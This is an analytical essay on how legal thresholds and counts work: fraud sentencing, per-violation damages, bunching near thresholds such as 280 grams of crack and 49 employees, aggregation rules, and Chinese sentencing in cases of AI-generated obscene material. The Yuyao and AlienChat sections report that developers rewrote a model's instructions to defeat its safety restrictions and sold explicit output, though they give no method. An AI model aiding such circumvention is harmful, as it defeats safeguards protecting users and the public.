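A person normally has to actually lose money to count as a victim. In the invoice fraud, the 49,700 people who ignored the email therefore add to the intended loss but not to the victim count. The definition is wider for identity theft and includes anyone whose identifying details the offender used, even if a bank repaid them, because they can spend a long time sorting out their credit. But someone has to use the details. The primer describes a doctor's office assistant who sold the data of 141 patients to a partner,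 who used the details of 12 to open fraudulent credit card accounts. An appeals court counted 12 victims. China's 2017 rule would have counted all 141 records for the sale alone.

### Ten dollars from five people, and from 50,000

Counting only the adjustments for loss and number of victims, a wire fraud that takes $10 from each of five people stays at the starting level of 7. For someone with no criminal record, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) recommends zero to six months at that level. If the same person takes $10 from each of 50,000 people, the $500,000 loss adds 12 levels and having ten or more victims adds two. The range at level 21 is 37 to 46 months.

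The victim count does very little here. The tenth victim adds two levels when the total loss is only $100. After that, nothing changes until the 901st victim takes the loss past $9,000, and from then on only the money matters. The same $500,000 produces these results when different numbers of people lose it:

| Who lost the $500,000 | For loss | For victims | Level | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
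| 50,000 people, $10 each | 12 | 2 | 21 | 37–46 |
| 1 person, with substantial hardship | 12 | 2 | 21 | 37–46 |
| 5 people, all with substantial hardship | 12 | 4 | 23 | 46–57 |
| 25 people, all with substantial hardship | 12 | 6 | 25 | 57–71 |

The current guideline recommends the same sentence for ruining one person as for taking $10 from each of 50,000 people. Under the 2010 guideline, the 50,000-victim fraud would have reached level 27, with a range of 70 to 87 months. The current version seems closer to right on harm, since losing $10 does little harm to anyone. It may be weaker on deterrence, because few people report a $10 loss, and offenders who expect to escape detection need a heavier sentence to deter them.

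A case close to this example reached the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Kirilyuk* (2022). A group stole the details of nearly 120,000 American Express cards and charged them through sham online businesses, usually $15 to $30 at a time so that cardholders would not notice. It also ran phone lines to refund people who complained, which kept them from calling American Express. The group took about $1.4 million, or less than $12 a card, and the intended loss was about $3.4 million.

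The trial judge used neither figure and instead applied the Commission's commentary, which counted each stolen card as at least $500 of loss, whatever the offender charged to it. Multiplying 119,913 cards by $500 gives $59,956,500, which raised the addition for loss from 16 levels to 22. The 120,000 victims added two levels, the same as ten victims would have. Ruslan Kirilyuk received 27 years.

The appeals court threw out the $500 minimum, reasoning that the figure added punishment and did not measure loss. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that an earlier ruling bound the panel. Kirilyuk was later sentenced to 236 months, just under 20 years, and the Ninth Circuit let that sentence stand in another *United States v. Kirilyuk* ruling. The Sixth Circuit had already criticised the same minimum in *United States v. Riccardi* (2021), where applying it to 1,505 stolen gift cards produced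 a loss of $752,500.

Other judges still use the rule. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Ivonne Lezcano* (2025) records a trial court adding $31,000 for 62 stolen access devices. As the Eighth Circuit noted in a later case, the Supreme Court has agreed to decide, in *Beaird v. United States*, how far judges must defer to the Commission's commentary. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, on the argument in October 2026, describes the justices as sceptical of ending that deference. Their decision could settle whether a rule like the $500 minimum survives. That rule matters more than the loss table for anyone who automates small thefts, because it counts each stolen card as at least $500, however little was taken.

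### Duties that begin at a number of people

Some laws count people to decide what an organisation must do before or after something goes wrong. Under US health privacy rules, a hospital or insurer that loses control of patients' records must tell every affected patient, however few there are. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the organisation must also notify the federal health department within 60 days, and the department posts the breach on a public website. For smaller breaches, the organisation can keep a log and report to the department once a year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the organisation must also alert the local news media.

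This threshold mostly determines how quickly and publicly a breach is disclosed. It doesn't depend on how sensitive the records are, so a hospital can leave a leak of 499 psychiatric files for its annual report but must report a leak of 500 appointment reminders sooner. A weighted count like the Chinese one would distinguish between the two, but a hospital would then have to classify every record during a breach before it knew its deadline.

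Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a threshold of 45 million monthly users determines which online platforms count as the largest and have to prepare in advance. The figure is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5 per cent or more. Few legal thresholds have this kind of adjustment built in. Platforms have to publish their user counts at least every six months, and a platform that regulators have designated stays under the rules until its count has been below the threshold for a full year.

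### Awards with no line to cross

Copyright awards can reach $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. Other civil laws also set amounts per violation. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a person who receives an unlawful automated call can sue for $500, or for up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans the sale and purchase of fake consumer reviews, including those that AI systems write. The maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so if each review counts as a violation, the maximum total rises with each one.

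Such a price applies from the first violation, and the total has no cap. In the wire fraud example, going from five victims to 50,000 moved the offender from at most a few months in prison to a little over three years. Going from five unlawful calls to 50,000 raises the caller's minimum liability from $2,500 to $25 million. Automation makes each further call nearly free to place, but each one still adds $500 in liability.

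Damages set per violation can add up to totals that legislatures probably didn't foresee. In 2019 a jury in Oregon found that ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products, had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls. At $500 each, the damages came to $925,220,000, though the harm to most people was a few seconds of annoyance. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether so large a total violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. Anthropic, an AI company, also faced damages counted per work for pirated books it had downloaded. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, which was four times the statutory minimum of $750 and a fiftieth of the maximum for wilful infringement.

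A penalty per item also stops deterring violators once the total exceeds what they can pay. At $500 per call, a company with assets of $100,000 has no more assets to lose after its 200th call, and the next million calls only add to a judgment that will go uncollected.

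## How do people and prosecutors behave near a legal number?

A public legal threshold gives people a reason to get cases onto the side they prefer. A company can stop hiring one worker short of the threshold, and a prosecutor can look for the last few grams of a drug that bring a longer sentence. Economists were measuring this behaviour well before generative AI, mostly by counting cases close to a threshold.

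### Bunching

Economists use the word bunching for an unusual number of cases just on one side of a threshold, which is a sign that people are responding to it. To measure it, a researcher picks a narrow band next to the line and compares the share of cases found there with the share that would be there without the line:

excess = observed share − expected share

Researchers can count the observed share of cases in the band, but they have to estimate the share expected without the threshold, and the result is only as good as that estimate. Some fit a smooth curve to the cases further away and use its height inside the band. Others use the share of cases in the band before lawmakers set a threshold there.

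Rounding is the usual source of error in interpreting a cluster of cases at a threshold. A police officer who estimates the value of a stolen bicycle writes $500 far more often than $487, whatever the law, so a cluster at a $500 threshold may only reflect habit. A threshold at a less round number, such as 280, avoids this problem.

### 280 grams of crack

In 1983 the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook imagined a rule under which prosecutors would pursue every sale of more than 50 grams of cocaine and no others, and predicted that people would change their conduct to exploit it. Congress added quantity thresholds to federal drug law later that decade. Fifty grams of crack cocaine carried a ten-year minimum sentence until August 2010, when the Fair Sentencing Act raised the threshold to 280 grams. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025), which quotes Easterbrook, uses this increase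 to study who changed their behavior in response.

The study compares 41,253 crack cases from 1999 to 2010 with 9,020 from 2011 to 2015. The share with a recorded quantity of at least 280 grams but less than 290 rose from about 0.5 per cent in the earlier group to about 3.8 per cent in the later one. If the share had not changed, about 300 fewer people would have had a recorded quantity just over the 280-gram threshold.

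Tuttle then checked each stage of a case to find where the cluster began. Surveys of drug use and selling showed no change that could explain it. Police seizure records had no cluster at 280 grams, and in Florida the state courts' share of large cases did not change. The cluster appears in the US attorneys' case files. Roughly 30 per cent of federal prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010 had more cases in the band than the old rate would predict, and two stricter methods gave figures between 22 and 30 per cent. Prosecutors who clustered cases at the old 50-gram line in one district tended to do the same after moving to another.

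Prosecutors can do this because the weight at sentencing need not match the weight that police seized. They can rely on an informant's account of past sales, and in a conspiracy they can attribute the whole group's sales to each member. The data fit this explanation well. Among Black and Hispanic defendants, the share just over 280 grams rose by 7.4 percentage points for those with a conspiracy charge and by 0.9 points for those without one.

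The economist David Bjerk has suggested a more charitable explanation for such clusters, that the two sides bargain a larger quantity down to the threshold. If so, the number of cases above 290 grams should have fallen, but Tuttle found no drop there. The number fell between 50 and 280 grams instead, and that decline accounts for about 80 per cent of the new cluster, though the margin of error runs from under half to more than all of it. The cluster was also larger among defendants who went to trial, who had therefore not agreed to a quantity in a plea deal.

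In June 2013 the Supreme Court made these quantities harder to prove. Under *Alleyne v. United States*, a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises a minimum sentence, whereas a judge could previously find it on the balance of probabilities. In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases in the band fell from 9.1 per cent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 per cent in 2014–2016. Among cases that arrived just after the ruling, the share was about 15 points below a peak shortly before it, but that estimate is rough and is no longer statistically significant when Tuttle looks only at the 60 days on either side of the ruling. Still, the drop suggests that some of the quantities would not have convinced a jury.

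The rise was 3.4 points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white defendants, although recorded quantities between 60 and 280 grams had looked nearly identical across these groups before 2010. The later years include only 544 white defendants, but when Tuttle ran 500 simulations that assumed no difference by race, only six produced a gap as large. A state-level measure of racial hostility, based on Google searches for a slur, accounts for most of the gap, but this correlation across states can't show what motivated any one prosecutor. Cooper's *The Power of Minimum Sentencing* reports large racial disparities in minimum-sentence cases for all five of the most commonly trafficked drugs. Clusters are harder to interpret for the drugs other than crack, because their thresholds fall at fairly natural stopping points and have never changed.

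Tuttle found no sign that dealers had begun keeping to 270 grams. Carrying less would have done little to keep them under the threshold, because a dealer's total can include what partners sold and what an informant remembers. Adding up these amounts also gives prosecutors room to choose the total.

### Forty-nine employees

French companies take on several duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council, an elected body that management must consult. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the sizes of French firms between 1995 and 2007 to estimate what these duties cost.

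Firm sizes normally follow a power law, which means that a graph of the number of firms against their size is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The French graph has a bulge just below 50 employees and a valley just above it, and then continues as a straight line at a lower level. In the model that Garicano and colleagues use to explain this, a manager of ability α chooses the number of workers n that brings the most profit:

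profit = αf(n) − wn, if n is 49 or less

profit = αf(n) − τwn − F, if n is 50 or more

Here f(n) is what n workers produce, w is the wage, τ is a multiplier for the extra cost per worker under the rules, and F is a fixed cost. In one numerical example, the rules add 1 per cent to the cost of each worker, plus a fixed cost of 7 per cent of one worker's wage. A firm that would have had 61 employees without the rules then makes the same profit with 49 as with 60. Firms with slightly less able managers stay at 49, and no firm chooses a size from 50 to 59.

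Garicano and colleagues estimate from the real data that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if French wages could fall freely. Workers lose most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages without bearing the duties.

These results depend on how many employees each firm reported on its tax return. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt the same figure from the payroll records that firms file for social security, where mistakes bring fines, and the spike at 49 vanished. The share of firms that reported fewer employees than they had jumps from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern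 that honest confusion about how to count would not produce.

A firm that declares a false headcount on its tax return faces no tax penalty for the error. The false number is useful because the declared figure is often the only public one, so a trade union looking for companies without a works council has little other information to use. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from around 25 per cent to 60 per cent once the declared headcount passed 49.

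Garicano and colleagues report that their findings hold up when they allow for evasion, but the payroll evidence is hard to dismiss. Much of what looked like firms staying small seems to have been firms understating their size. If so, the estimate of 3.4 per cent of GDP is probably too high, because it assumes that firms above the threshold bear the duties. Bunching in a reported figure does not by itself show whether people changed their behaviour or only their reports.

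### The price of a felony

US states treat theft as a felony once the stolen goods are worth more than a set amount. Thirty states raised the amount between 2000 and 2012, partly to keep up with inflation and partly to save prison space for more serious crimes. Oklahoma raised its amount from $50 to $500 in 2001. Critics warned that thieves would take advantage.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Effects of Changing Felony Theft Thresholds* (2017) tracked crime in the 30 states that raised their thresholds, from three years before each change to three years after. After adjusting for population, employment and income, it found no statistically significant effect on property crime or on larceny, which includes shoplifting. From 1998 to 2015, both fell by an average of between 34 and 40 per cent, in the states that raised their thresholds and in the 20 that did not. States with higher thresholds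 in 2015 did not have more theft than states with lower ones. A follow-up, Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Can Safely Raise Their Felony Theft Thresholds, Research Shows*, reports that property crime in South Carolina fell 15 per cent in the three years after the state doubled its threshold to $2,000.

This is weak evidence of how thieves behave near the threshold. Pew counted reported crimes of every value, and its property crime figure includes burglary, where the value of the goods usually doesn't affect whether the offence is a felony. A thief who used to stop at $450 and now stops at $950 still adds one theft to the statistics.

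*Punishment and Crime*, Jackson's paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examines only thefts worth between the old felony threshold and the new one. Their average value rose by 2 per cent within 120 days of the change. Within five years, however, both the value and the number of these thefts had fallen in low-wage areas, the number by 13 per cent. The Boston Fed's *The Impact of Felony Larceny Thresholds on Crime in New England* also reports that value rose by 2 per cent in the short run and that the number of thefts did not rise.

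The main challenge to Pew came later. *Better stealing than dealing* (Billings, Makowsky and colleagues, 2025) studied forty states that raised their felony theft thresholds between 2005 and 2019 and found that theft rose by a growing margin. The increase appeared in arrests within six months and lasted for the three years studied, according to Makowsky's summary, also titled *Better Stealing than Dealing* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025). Burglary and robbery, which are felonies at any value, did not change. Arrests for drug dealing fell, and people who had been in prison for dealing were less likely to return for it. The researchers interpret this as dealers switching to theft.

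Pew used crimes reported to the police over whole years, while Billings and colleagues used arrests and returns to prison. Arrests depend on the police as well as on thieves, though Billings and colleagues found no change in how actively officers enforced the law. The newer study is better designed for this question. When states change their laws at different times, a simple before-and-after model can use states that have already changed as the comparison for states that change later, which hides an effect that grows over time. Billings and colleagues avoided this by comparing each wave of reforms separately. Pew's finding of no effect now looks doubtful, at least for theft itself.

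Reported values of stolen goods cluster so heavily at felony thresholds that Makowsky's team could not use the usual method of comparing cases just above and just below. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Princeton thesis, examined Virginia, which raised its threshold from $200 to $500 in 2018 and to $1,000 in 2020. Values clustered around each new threshold, more strongly above it than below. Thieves trying to avoid a felony would produce a cluster below the threshold, so the cluster above it suggests that whoever prices the goods is partly responsible, much as prosecutors are for the clustering of crack quantities. When prosecutors in Fairfax County, Virginia, announced in 2020 that they would not charge thefts under $1,500 as felonies, values began to cluster there too, although the statutory threshold was still $1,000.

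### Deposits of $9,500

Banking law has dealt with deliberate splitting for longer than most other areas of law. Under rules based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a US bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Customers soon learned to bring in less at a time. As a first defence, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and add up to more than $10,000 in a business day. Someone can still avoid the report by spreading the deposits over a week or over several banks.

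In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime, known as structuring, to split a transaction in order to evade the report. The offence applies even if the money was legally obtained and no single deposit exceeds the reporting threshold.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a defendant must know. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in October 1988 and had a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to visit local banks. Banks had the same duty to report, so Ratzlaf bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

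He admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports. But the penalty clause covered only a person "willfully violating" the law, and the Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, the appeals courts had all ruled the other way until one disagreed in 1993. Justice Ginsburg's opinion argued that structuring is not always sinister. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to lower the chance of a tax audit, and other people might want to hide their wealth from burglars or a former spouse. She also cited an 1862 Stamp Act that taxed cheques of $20 or more, under which someone could legally avoid the tax by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques. The Treasury had once proposed making banks warn customers about the offence, but dropped the idea.

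Congress responded within nine months, in September 1994, by giving the offence its own penalty clause, which applies to "whoever violates this section" and omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant split the money to avoid the report, so the defendant has to know that the report exists. But not knowing that splitting is a crime is no longer a defence, so Ginsburg's shopkeeper would now be guilty. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten for someone who is also breaking another federal law or whose structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Attempted structuring is also a crime. Concern about innocent depositors persisted, and in 2019 Congress barred the tax authorities from seizing money for structuring unless it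 came from an illegal source or the deposits were meant to hide another crime.

### Rules that add the pieces together

Structuring law requires proof of purpose. Most other rules against splitting let a court add up the pieces, and they differ in what someone must prove first.

| Rule | Whose acts count | Link between the acts | Counting window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's cash report | One person's, as far as the bank knows | None | One business day |
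| Structuring offence | Those of anyone who splits the money or helps | Purpose of evading the report | None |
| US hacking law, loss total | The offender's | Related course of conduct, for losses on other computers | One year |
| China, online defamation | One person's | None | One year |
| Theft, Model Penal Code | The thief's | One scheme or course of conduct | None |
| US sentencing, relevant conduct | The defendant's, plus foreseeable acts of partners | Same course of conduct, or common scheme or plan | None |
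| Attempt | The defendant's | Intent to complete the whole offence | None |

In a state where theft becomes a felony above $1,000, a shoplifter might steal $150 worth of goods every other month, from a different shop each time, for a total of eight thefts. The thefts add up to $1,200, but no twelve-month period includes more than six of them, or $900. They would therefore stay below the felony threshold under a rule that combines only thefts within one year, but would exceed it under a rule that combines all thefts in one scheme, provided the prosecutor could prove there was a scheme. A fixed window is easy to prove, but a thief can avoid the threshold by spreading thefts over a longer period. A test of common purpose has no time limit but requires evidence of intent.

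The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act counts losses toward its $5,000 threshold over a one-year period. Prosecutors may include losses from attacks on other computers only if the attacks belong to a "related course of conduct", which the Act does not define. A court may also count the harm that an attempted attack would have caused if it had succeeded.

China's defamation interpretation requires less, because the acts that Article 4 adds up over a year need not be part of a plan. The article refers to defaming "others", so lies about different people can apparently count toward the same total. It requires "multiple" acts but doesn't specify a number. The accuser still has to show that the same person was behind every post and knew that each was false.

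For theft, the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have borrowed from, allows courts to add up amounts taken under "one scheme or course of conduct", from one victim or several. California's version came from *People v. Bailey* (1961), a case about welfare payments that were each too small to count as grand theft, the more serious grade of theft. The court added them together because they followed from one intention, one general impulse and one plan, and the legislature has since written that test into the statute. Proposition 36, which voters approved in November 2024, lets prosecutors combine the value of separate thefts, such as our shoplifter's, in a single charge without having to prove they were part of one plan.

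US federal sentencing goes furthest in adding separate acts together. Under the doctrine of relevant conduct, a judge who sentences someone for fraud, theft or drug dealing counts every act in the same course of conduct or common scheme, including acts that prosecutors never charged. In the Sentencing Commission's example, a dealer makes three sales of 10, 15 and 20 grams and is convicted of only one, but the judge uses the total of 45 grams. Acts in a common scheme must share at least one substantial feature, such as the victims, the accomplices or the method. For a course of conduct, the judge considers how similar and regular the acts were and how much time passed between them. A partner's acts count if they were foreseeable and furthered what the two had agreed to do together. The judge needs only to find these facts more likely than not, although since 2024 conduct of which a federal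 court has acquitted the defendant generally does not count.

The ten-year minimum for crack is stricter, because appeals courts have generally refused to add together a dealer's separate sales to reach its 280-gram threshold unless prosecutors charge a conspiracy. That probably helps explain why the cases clustered at 280 grams are mostly conspiracy cases.

An attempt charge depends on the total the defendant was aiming for and whether he took a substantial step towards it, so the court doesn't need to add anything up. If police stop a thief who has loaded $600 of goods from a warehouse, a felony charge depends on evidence that he meant to take more than $1,000, such as an empty lorry and a list. This approach suits crimes in which the offender chooses the quantity, but it is hard to apply to view counts because few people who post a lie record how many readers they want.

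## What happens to a count when content costs almost nothing to make?

The 2004 Chinese interpretation sets three tiers for people who deal in obscene images for profit, starting at 200, 1,000 and 5,000 images. The highest tier carries ten years to life in prison. A home computer that makes one image every ten seconds would reach 200 images in 33 minutes, 1,000 in under three hours and 5,000 in about 14 hours, and could run mostly unattended.

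When many offenders use AI to mass-produce content, nearly every case exceeds the highest tier, so the count no longer separates minor cases from serious ones. In three widely reported cases in 2025 and 2026, Chinese courts sentenced people who had sold AI-made obscene material. The total output in each case corresponded to at least ten years in prison, but the longest sentence was four years.

### Yuyao: 370,000 images, 170,000 yuan

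In July 2024 a programmer named Zheng, who had worked on AI at a large Chinese games company, saw a foreign erotic chatbot and decided to build something similar for money. *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), describes the case. Zheng and five others rewrote the instructions that steer an existing AI model until its safety restrictions stopped working. They opened the service on a foreign platform in January 2025. Customers bought credits, chose a character to chat with, and spent further credits on images. Police had arrested all six by the end of September.

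The service had by then produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, and customers had paid $24,000, or about 170,000 yuan. Examiners checked a random sample of 12,500 stills and all the animated images. They found more than 9,000 of the stills and more than 5,000 of the animations obscene. Applying the sample's rate to all the stills gives:

9,000 / 12,500 = 72%

72% × 370,000 ≈ 266,000 obscene images

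266,000 / 5,000 ≈ 53

The output was therefore about 53 times the top-tier threshold of 5,000. Whether a sample can prove a total is disputed, but the 9,000 stills that examiners looked at exceed that threshold on their own. The animations make matters worse for the defendants, because the interpretation treats animated films as video files, and 500 of those are enough for the top tier. A court that only counted files would have had to find "especially serious" circumstances.

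The Yuyao court found "serious" circumstances instead, which carry three to ten years. The six defendants received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, plus fines, and none appealed.

Sentencing by income would explain this result. The middle tier for money starts at 50,000 yuan and the top tier at 250,000, so 170,000 yuan falls in the middle tier, where the court put the case. This is an inference, because the newspaper does not report that the court sentenced by income. The judges could also have started from the number of images and discounted it, but they would have had to ignore more than 98 per cent of the 266,000 images to get below 5,000, and it is hard to see how any ordinary discount would do that.

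The defendants argued mainly that they had not made the images, because customers chose the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that customers could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over what the model produced. Under this reasoning, every image that any customer requested counts as the defendants' own, which affects the count as well as the question of guilt.

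### Wucheng: seven sellers, each with a separate total

Prosecutors in Wucheng, a district of the city of Jinhua, said openly that they used money as the measure. *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reported in April that Jinhua police had detained eight suspects after a fan of Chinese comics complained about accounts selling obscene images. Seven people went to court, and *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (中国新闻周刊, 2026), a magazine article based on the prosecutors' account, covers the case from that point.

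One of the seven, Chen, had been a restaurant waiter. After seeing a blogger explain how to make such pictures with AI, Chen began making obscene versions of cartoon characters and selling them in online fan groups. Members voted for the character they wanted next, and a pack cost 5 to 20 yuan. The other six worked in much the same way. In a little over a year, the seven sold more than 130,000 images and made more than 160,000 yuan.

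The defendants had generated their pictures with different software and source material and delivered them in different ways, but all had taken payment through WeChat and Alipay. Prosecutors therefore had the police collect the payment records. From chats with known buyers, they worked out the typical prices, such as 5, 10 or 15 yuan, and picked out incoming payments of those amounts. The defendants then identified transfers from friends, which the prosecutors removed. Each defendant's remaining sales became the basis for both conviction and sentence.

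The average seller had sold about 18,600 images, more than three times the 5,000 needed for the top tier. The average income was about 23,000 yuan, which falls in the basic tier, where the maximum sentence is three years. On 26 October 2026 the court imposed terms of eight months to two years and suspended all of them, citing clean records, guilty pleas and the return of the money. Chinese courts can suspend only prison terms of three years or less, so the court could not have suspended a top-tier sentence.

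The Wucheng and Yuyao cases involved almost the same amount of money, but their outcomes differed largely because of aggregation. The Yuyao defendants were a team, so each answered for the team's 170,000 yuan, while the Wucheng sellers answered only for their own sales. If the six people in Yuyao had been strangers who each earned a sixth of the total, about 28,000 yuan, all would have fallen in the basic tier. If the seven people in Wucheng had worked together, their 160,000 yuan would have put them all in the middle tier, where a suspended sentence is possible only if the court imposes exactly three years or goes below the tier's minimum.

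### AlienChat: income in the top tier too

AlienChat, a companion chatbot launched in Shanghai in 2023 by two developers, does not fit this pattern. 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a newspaper report on the appeal, summarises the first judgment. The developers connected the app to a foreign language model and wrote instructions that got past its restrictions. They promoted the app by ranking characters by popularity and rewarding the users who created them. By April 2024, when police arrested the developers, AlienChat had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan in membership fees.

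Examiners read 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and judged 3,618 of the chats, or 29 per cent, to be obscene. Those chats came from 141 of the users. In September 2025 a district court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years and the other to eighteen months.

The table tests the four-year sentence against each unit in the interpretation that could apply.

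| Counted unit | AlienChat's figure | Top-tier line | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene chats that examiners read | 3,618 | 5,000 | Middle |
| Obscene chats of all paying users (estimate) | About 580,000 | 5,000 | Top |
| Registered members | 116,000 | 5,000 | Top |
| Income (yuan) | 3.63 million | 250,000 | Top |

The estimate in the second row assumes that the other paying users resembled those in the sample, who averaged about 24 obscene chats each. Only the count of chats that examiners read falls in the middle tier, which includes a four-year sentence. But meeting the top-tier threshold in any one row should be enough for a sentence of at least ten years.

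*China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the first court found the quantity of material, the number of members and the income all far above the threshold for a crime. The court also accepted that the chats were not the kind of content that spreads. Neither Zhang nor the reports on the appeal give the court's reason for a sentence six years below the top-tier minimum, so any explanation is an inference.

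The court may have doubted that all of the income came from obscenity, since users also paid for ordinary conversation. But even 29 per cent of the fees, matching the share of sampled chats that were obscene, is about 1.05 million yuan, four times the top-tier line. The income would have fallen into the middle tier only if the court had attributed less than 7 per cent of the fees to obscene material, although 94 per cent of the sampled customers had obscene chats.

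Another possible explanation is formal mitigation, which lets a Chinese court sentence one tier lower when the defendant has a recognised mitigating factor, such as having turned himself in or played a minor part. One tier below the top is three to ten years, which would allow the main developer's four years, but it is unclear what the mitigating factor would have been, since his lawyer said he pleaded not guilty. The second developer's eighteen months are two tiers below the top, so a single step down explains them only if the court started from the middle tier.

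The explanation that best fits what the court is known to have accepted is that private chats do less harm. The main developer's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, made this argument in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. The chats were between one user and a machine, the users steered them, and nobody shared them publicly, so Zhou asked whom they had harmed. An unnamed analyst in the same article answered that a service designed to give paying users explicit content endangers society even if each chat is private. Both could be right, because the service could be bad enough to punish even if the number of chats is a poor guide to how severely.

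On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court kept both prison terms but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. The offence had also changed at each earlier stage, according to *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). The police detained the main developer for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating it, along with a separate internet offence, but charged only disseminating. The first court then convicted for producing.

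The label affects which units a court can count. Under the 2004 interpretation, the member threshold covers people who publish, sell or disseminate obscene material through a membership scheme, so it is a poor fit for a conviction for producing alone. Adding "disseminating" solves this problem. It might also have justified a longer sentence, particularly if the private nature of the chats had lowered the original one. But Chinese appeal courts may not increase a sentence when only the defendants have appealed, and the press reports mention no appeal by prosecutors. The unchanged terms are therefore weak evidence that the appeal judges thought four years was right.

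AlienChat's sentences also look light beside older ones. Sixth Tone's *Incomplete and Opaque* describes the 99 Erotica forum, which was also funded mainly by members' fees and whose operator received 12 years in 2005. 检察日报 (2024) reported that a man named Ma received ten years, the minimum for the top tier, for selling more than 7,600 obscene discs by post to a few dozen customers. A different interpretation sets the counts for physical discs, but both interpretations come under the same article of the Criminal Law. Ma had to buy in and ship each disc, so the count was at least good evidence that he had traded steadily for two and a half years.

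### Fifty yuan an image

The three cases can be set side by side. The Wucheng figures are averages per person.

| | Yuyao | Wucheng | AlienChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | About 266,000 obscene images | 18,600 images | About 580,000 obscene chats |
| Tier by output | Top | Top | Top |
| Income (yuan) | 170,000 | 23,000 | 3.63 million |
| Tier by income | Middle | Basic | Top |
| Sentences | 3 years 1 month to 3 years 10 months | 8 months to 2 years, suspended | 4 years and 18 months |

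Output and income disagree about Yuyao and Wucheng because of an exchange rate built into the 2004 interpretation. The basic offence begins at 200 images or 10,000 yuan, so the two measures agree only if each image earns 50 yuan. Suppose someone sells n images at r yuan each. The images are n/200 times the basic line and the income is nr/10,000 times it. Dividing the one by the other gives the gap between them:

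gap = (n/200) / (nr/10,000) = 50/r

The number of images cancels out, so the gap depends only on the price per image. Each tier begins at five times the threshold of the one below, so a gap of 25 can separate the measures by two full tiers. The gap was about 41 in Wucheng, where an image earned about 1.2 yuan, and 78 in Yuyao, where an obscene image earned about 0.64 yuan.

The drafters never claimed that 50 yuan was the market price of an image, and perhaps it never was. But the calculation shows why the problem gets worse as production gets cheaper. Competition between sellers pushes the price, r, towards the cost of making one more image. As r falls towards zero, the gap grows without limit, and the sentence comes to depend almost entirely on whether the court counts the images or the money earned from them.

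Income is a better measure of the business, though it can also saturate. AlienChat's paying users had spent about 150 yuan each, so an app would have needed only about 1,650 such customers to pass the 250,000-yuan threshold. That is a small business for software that can serve another user at little extra cost. The interpretation also sets its money thresholds in 2004 yuan.

Income is also zero for someone who gives the material away, however much they distribute, a weakness that didn't come up in these cases. Chinese law covers free distribution under a separate article with a maximum sentence of two years, so the image count determines whether there is a crime but can't raise the sentence beyond that.

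### Precedents from players and cloud drives

Chinese courts had dealt with inflated counts before generative AI. The video player Kuaibo let users stream files from one another, and the company's servers kept copies of popular ones. In 2016 a Beijing court found that 21,251 of the videos examiners had checked on those servers were obscene, more than 40 times the top-tier threshold of 500. The court still found the circumstances only "serious" and sentenced the chief executive, Wang Xin, to three and a half years in prison.

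The usual justification for restraint is that such a company profits from what its users do. 高, in *论P2P共享服务提供者的刑事责任*, a law journal article on the Kuaibo case, argues that a provider should bear secondary responsibility when the people sharing files are too numerous to identify, but should be punished less than direct offenders deserve. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, took a similar view of AlienChat, telling the Beijing News that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users, and that it was questionable to punish helpers while leaving the users uncharged.

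The Yuyao and Shanghai courts rejected the premise by treating the developers as producers. That seems right for people who deliberately removed a model's restrictions to sell the result. But it also eliminates the most obvious legal ground for a reduced sentence, so a court that still wants to give one has to base it on the count.

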